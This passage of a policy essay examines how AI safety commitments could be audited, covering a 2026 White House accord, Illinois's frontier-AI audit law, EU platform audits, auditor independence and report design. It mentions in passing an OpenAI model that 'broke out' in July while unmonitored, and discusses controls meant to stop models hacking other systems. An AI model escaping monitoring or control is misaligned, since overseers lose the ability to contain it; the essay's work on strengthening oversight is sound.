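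The audit would probably work best if several bodies shared it. An audit firm could check the company's list of deployments and its records, an evaluation organisation could test the models, and a regulator could compel the company to cooperate with both. Academics could rescore the published results. Two recent schemes in the United States provide parts of this arrangement.

### The White House Accord

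On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. (In December the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

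1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the fixes happen.

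The auditor's job is to assess the controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the job more broadly, as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which would require testing the systems themselves. Mascellino's account follows the text layer by layer and is probably more accurate. A company and its auditor should still agree in writing on which reading to use before the work starts.

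The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and announced a schedule for its technical safety controls |
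| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum in-house standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

As Stan points out, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every deadline on this list before its auditor had examined anything. The board committee could review compliance on 31 January with no outside evidence, and the auditor may spend the first month without any minimum standards to audit against. The standards are also internal, so a company could make its audit easier to pass by setting weak ones. The commitment on the board meeting is weaker than the others, because each company only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

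A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord and that Trump called it "morally binding". According to Mascellino, the accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

As it stands, the accord would produce an audit of procedures. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system raises alerts as designed without asking for a list of what the company deploys. Such an audit could still be very useful, since one monitoring system may cover thousands of deployments. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out in July, and an auditor who asked what the monitoring covered would probably have noticed. The accord does not provide for the full list of deployments or the random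 sample from it that an auditor would need for a portfolio audit.

The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord sets no assessor qualifications or conflict-of-interest rules. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from the accreditation she recommends. Her criticism is still right, because a firm that helped design a developer's controls could then audit them, and nothing in the four layers rules this out except the word "independent".

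### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois Senate Bill 315 is the first law in the United States to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Earlier laws in California and New York made developers disclose how they manage risk, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the significant addition.

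The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The duty does not cover a ministry that runs 430 bought-in systems.

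From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, the company must hire an independent third party every year. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the company to:

- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
- review the framework yearly, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
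- publish a report on each new or substantially changed model, with summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report serious incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, because these are in other sections of the act. The audit is therefore narrower than the summary in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which describes it as covering the act's obligations generally.

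The word "follow" matters most for a safety audit. The act requires the company to comply with the framework it wrote, so an auditor who only confirms that the framework exists has not done the job. The duty to justify changes should also make companies less likely to revise their frameworks silently, though a company can publish a new version and a justification without marking every edit.

The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and the kind of information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted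 copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted copy, although another clause allows for the possibility that they sometimes hold an unredacted one.

The act gives auditors a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the company published. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The whistleblower section protects safety staff who report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not list the auditor among these recipients. Other laws may protect an employee who tells the auditor about a breach, and the auditor should find out whether they do before the interviews begin.

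For the most part, the act would not produce an audit of all deployments. It covers only catastrophic risk from the largest developers' frontier models. Catastrophic risk here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and only if it happens in certain ways, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon. The act doesn't cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants. Within those limits, an auditor could list every release and every major internal use and check each against the framework, but the act doesn't require this. It also doesn't define substantial compliance, so one auditor might decide that an 80% compliance rate is substantial and another that it isn't, and neither has to publish a rate.

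The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. A company violates the act if it fails to have an audit or to comply with its own framework, so a published deviation gives the Attorney General an obvious lead. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the damage to its reputation is likely to be greater.

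Fining a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less, a problem Downs and colleagues described with treaties. An auditor should therefore report how demanding the framework is, and how it has changed, alongside the compliance result. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. The trial would be a good time to find out which promises can't be checked, provided the developer then clarifies them instead of deleting them.

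### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a working precedent. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates for society, and any voluntary commitments it has made under the act's codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

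The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A negative conclusion on any duty makes the overall opinion on the duties negative, so a company that failed one duty gets the same overall opinion as a company that failed ten. Readers have to look at the conclusions on individual duties to tell the two apart.

If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The company then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and describe what it will do instead. The audit report and the company's response both become public. Illinois also requires recommendations, but its act sets no deadline for answering them.

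The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, and several large services got a negative overall opinion. Penalties, however, have come mainly from investigations. The European Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, followed an investigation opened two years earlier, before any audit report existed. The audits may have supplied useful evidence, but this case doesn't show that a negative opinion leads to a fine. Fines can be large enough to matter, up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum is $30 million, ten times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

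These audits come closer to a portfolio audit than anything the accord or the Illinois act requires, because they cover a whole service and test practice as well as policy. But they cover only that service, so an audit of a video platform would include the AI that recommends videos but not the AI the platform's owner uses to screen job applicants.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

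In all three schemes, the company chooses its auditor and presumably pays it. An auditor who reports too many failures may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. This can distort the result even if nobody falsifies anything, because the auditor can agree to a narrow scope, accept a weak explanation, or describe a deviation as immaterial.

Illinois forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The European rules are stricter and set time limits that the Illinois act lacks. The auditor may not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, must promise not to sell any for a year afterwards, and may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Both sets of rules let the company change auditors after a bad report.

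Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies:

| Remedy | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure of financial relationships | Readers can see whether the auditor earns more from the company in other ways |
| Standard terms for every audit | A company can't shop around for the auditor who offers the easiest terms |
| Waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in both directions | Auditors have less reason to please a possible employer, and don't check their own recent work |
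| Other ways of paying | The auditor's income depends less on the company |
| Accreditation, and a body that audits the auditors | A careless auditor can lose the right to work |

Their model for the last of these is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. For AI, they want a non-profit body whose standards need government approval but which can move as fast as the industry. It could re-examine cases that an auditor had passed, as the New York State Comptroller did with the city department's cases.

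There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can make them more honest, though it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under that system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

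The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier to repeat than judging whether a safeguard was sufficient. But a state could easily try the same design. Illinois will already collect fees to administer the act, and it could also collect audit fees from developers and assign each one an auditor from an accredited list. Random assignment might be impractical, though, because there are only a handful of large developers and few qualified auditors, and a conflict of interest could rule out half of the list.

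Paying an auditor from public money removes its dependence on the developer but may make it dependent on a government that has its own reasons to prefer a good result, such as buying the developer's models or wanting it to beat foreign rivals. The ministry's case is simpler because parliament already funds the state audit office and the minister can't choose a different auditor.

### What the report should contain

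An audit report has to let a stranger work out how far to trust it. Here is what the ministry's auditor could publish about the promise to test every AI system for errors at least once a year:

| Item | The ministry's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every AI system in use during the audit year, including pilots; tested or not tested, with no judgement on whether the tests were good enough |
| Version of the commitment | The text in force on 1 January, with its hash and a note of later changes |
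| Coverage of the list | 430 systems known, about 500 estimated to exist; all 60 high-impact systems and a random 100 of the others examined |
| Deviation rate | 12.8% of the 430 known systems, with a 95% interval of 8% to 17%; 30% of the high-impact ones |
| Missing records | No record either way for ten of the 18 high-impact systems counted as failures; the overall rate would be 10.5% if all ten passed |
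| Unresolved reading | Whether a supplier's own test counts; if it does, two high-impact failures become passes and the overall rate is 12.3% |
| Redactions | Details of how the fraud system detects fraud; the auditor confirms that no conclusion depends on them |
| The ministry's response | Accepts 16 of the 18 high-impact failures, and disputes the two that a supplier tested |
| Date for checking repairs | 30 June |

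The report should also state the assurance level for each finding. An organisation would most like to leave out the entry on coverage, because without it the 12.8% figure appears to apply to all its systems.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The ministry could get ten working days with the draft, as regional directors do at the World Bank. The auditor changes the score if the ministry produces a lost test record, but if the ministry only dislikes the word "failed", the auditor prints the objection in the response and keeps the score. Publishing the ministry's comments on the draft would help readers see which kind of correction it asked for.

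Each redaction should come with a reason that readers can assess. Illinois requires companies to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. The auditor, who has read the missing text, should say whether it would change a reader's conclusions. The unredacted report can go to the board and, where the law permits, to a regulator.

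A finding also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Suppose the ministry replaces the language model behind its housing system in March. A test from February no longer shows how the system behaves, so the report should record that the system passed with the old model. The February test is still evidence of whether the ministry kept its promise that year.

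The check on repairs has to cover more than the cases the auditor found. The auditor found 28 systems without a test, but estimates that 55 of the 430 lack one. If the ministry tests only the 28, about 27 will remain untested. The ministry should search for the rest itself by 30 June. The auditor should then draw a new random sample from the other systems, because rechecking the original 100 would show only whether the ministry had fixed the cases in the report.

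### Whether anyone pays for a broken promise

Publishing a failure may change nothing. The best evidence on this comes from companies' promises about the climate. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set themselves a target for cutting emissions by 2020:

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
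| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped mentioning it, with no reported outcome | 320 | 31% |

The researchers found press coverage of the failure for only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets. They found no significant change in share prices, the tone of press coverage or environmental ratings, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet announcing the targets had earned companies better coverage and better ratings. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and face almost no consequences for missing it.

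The study also shows why an auditor has to start from the original list of promises. Of the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 633 (88%) met their target, but only 61% of all the companies that set a target demonstrably met it. Nearly four times as many companies silently dropped a target as admitted to missing one, and an auditor who read only the latest reports would not have known that the dropped targets had existed.

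Audits can still be useful. Hardly anyone knew about the 88 failures, so the study mostly shows what happens when failures get no attention. An audit report identifies and dates the failure, and journalists may be quicker to write about a dangerous AI model than about a missed emissions target. But an official auditor's attention isn't always enough. New York City's department did not investigate some of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

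The report therefore has to go to someone with the power to act on it. Under the accord, this is a committee of the company's board, which can dismiss managers or delay a release but also answers to shareholders. In Illinois it is the Attorney General. Customers can act too. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI, especially for areas such as health and defence. A supplier may worry more about a ministry refusing to renew its contract than about a $1 million fine.

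Consequences are easier to apply if people agree on them before they know who will face them. Before the audit of the example ministry starts, parliament could decide that any high-impact system without an error test by 30 June must stop until it has one. Some of those systems pay people's benefits, so the ministry would need enough caseworkers to take over. If it doesn't have enough, parliament could grant a short extension to any benefit system it can't cover and require a named official to explain the delay publicly.
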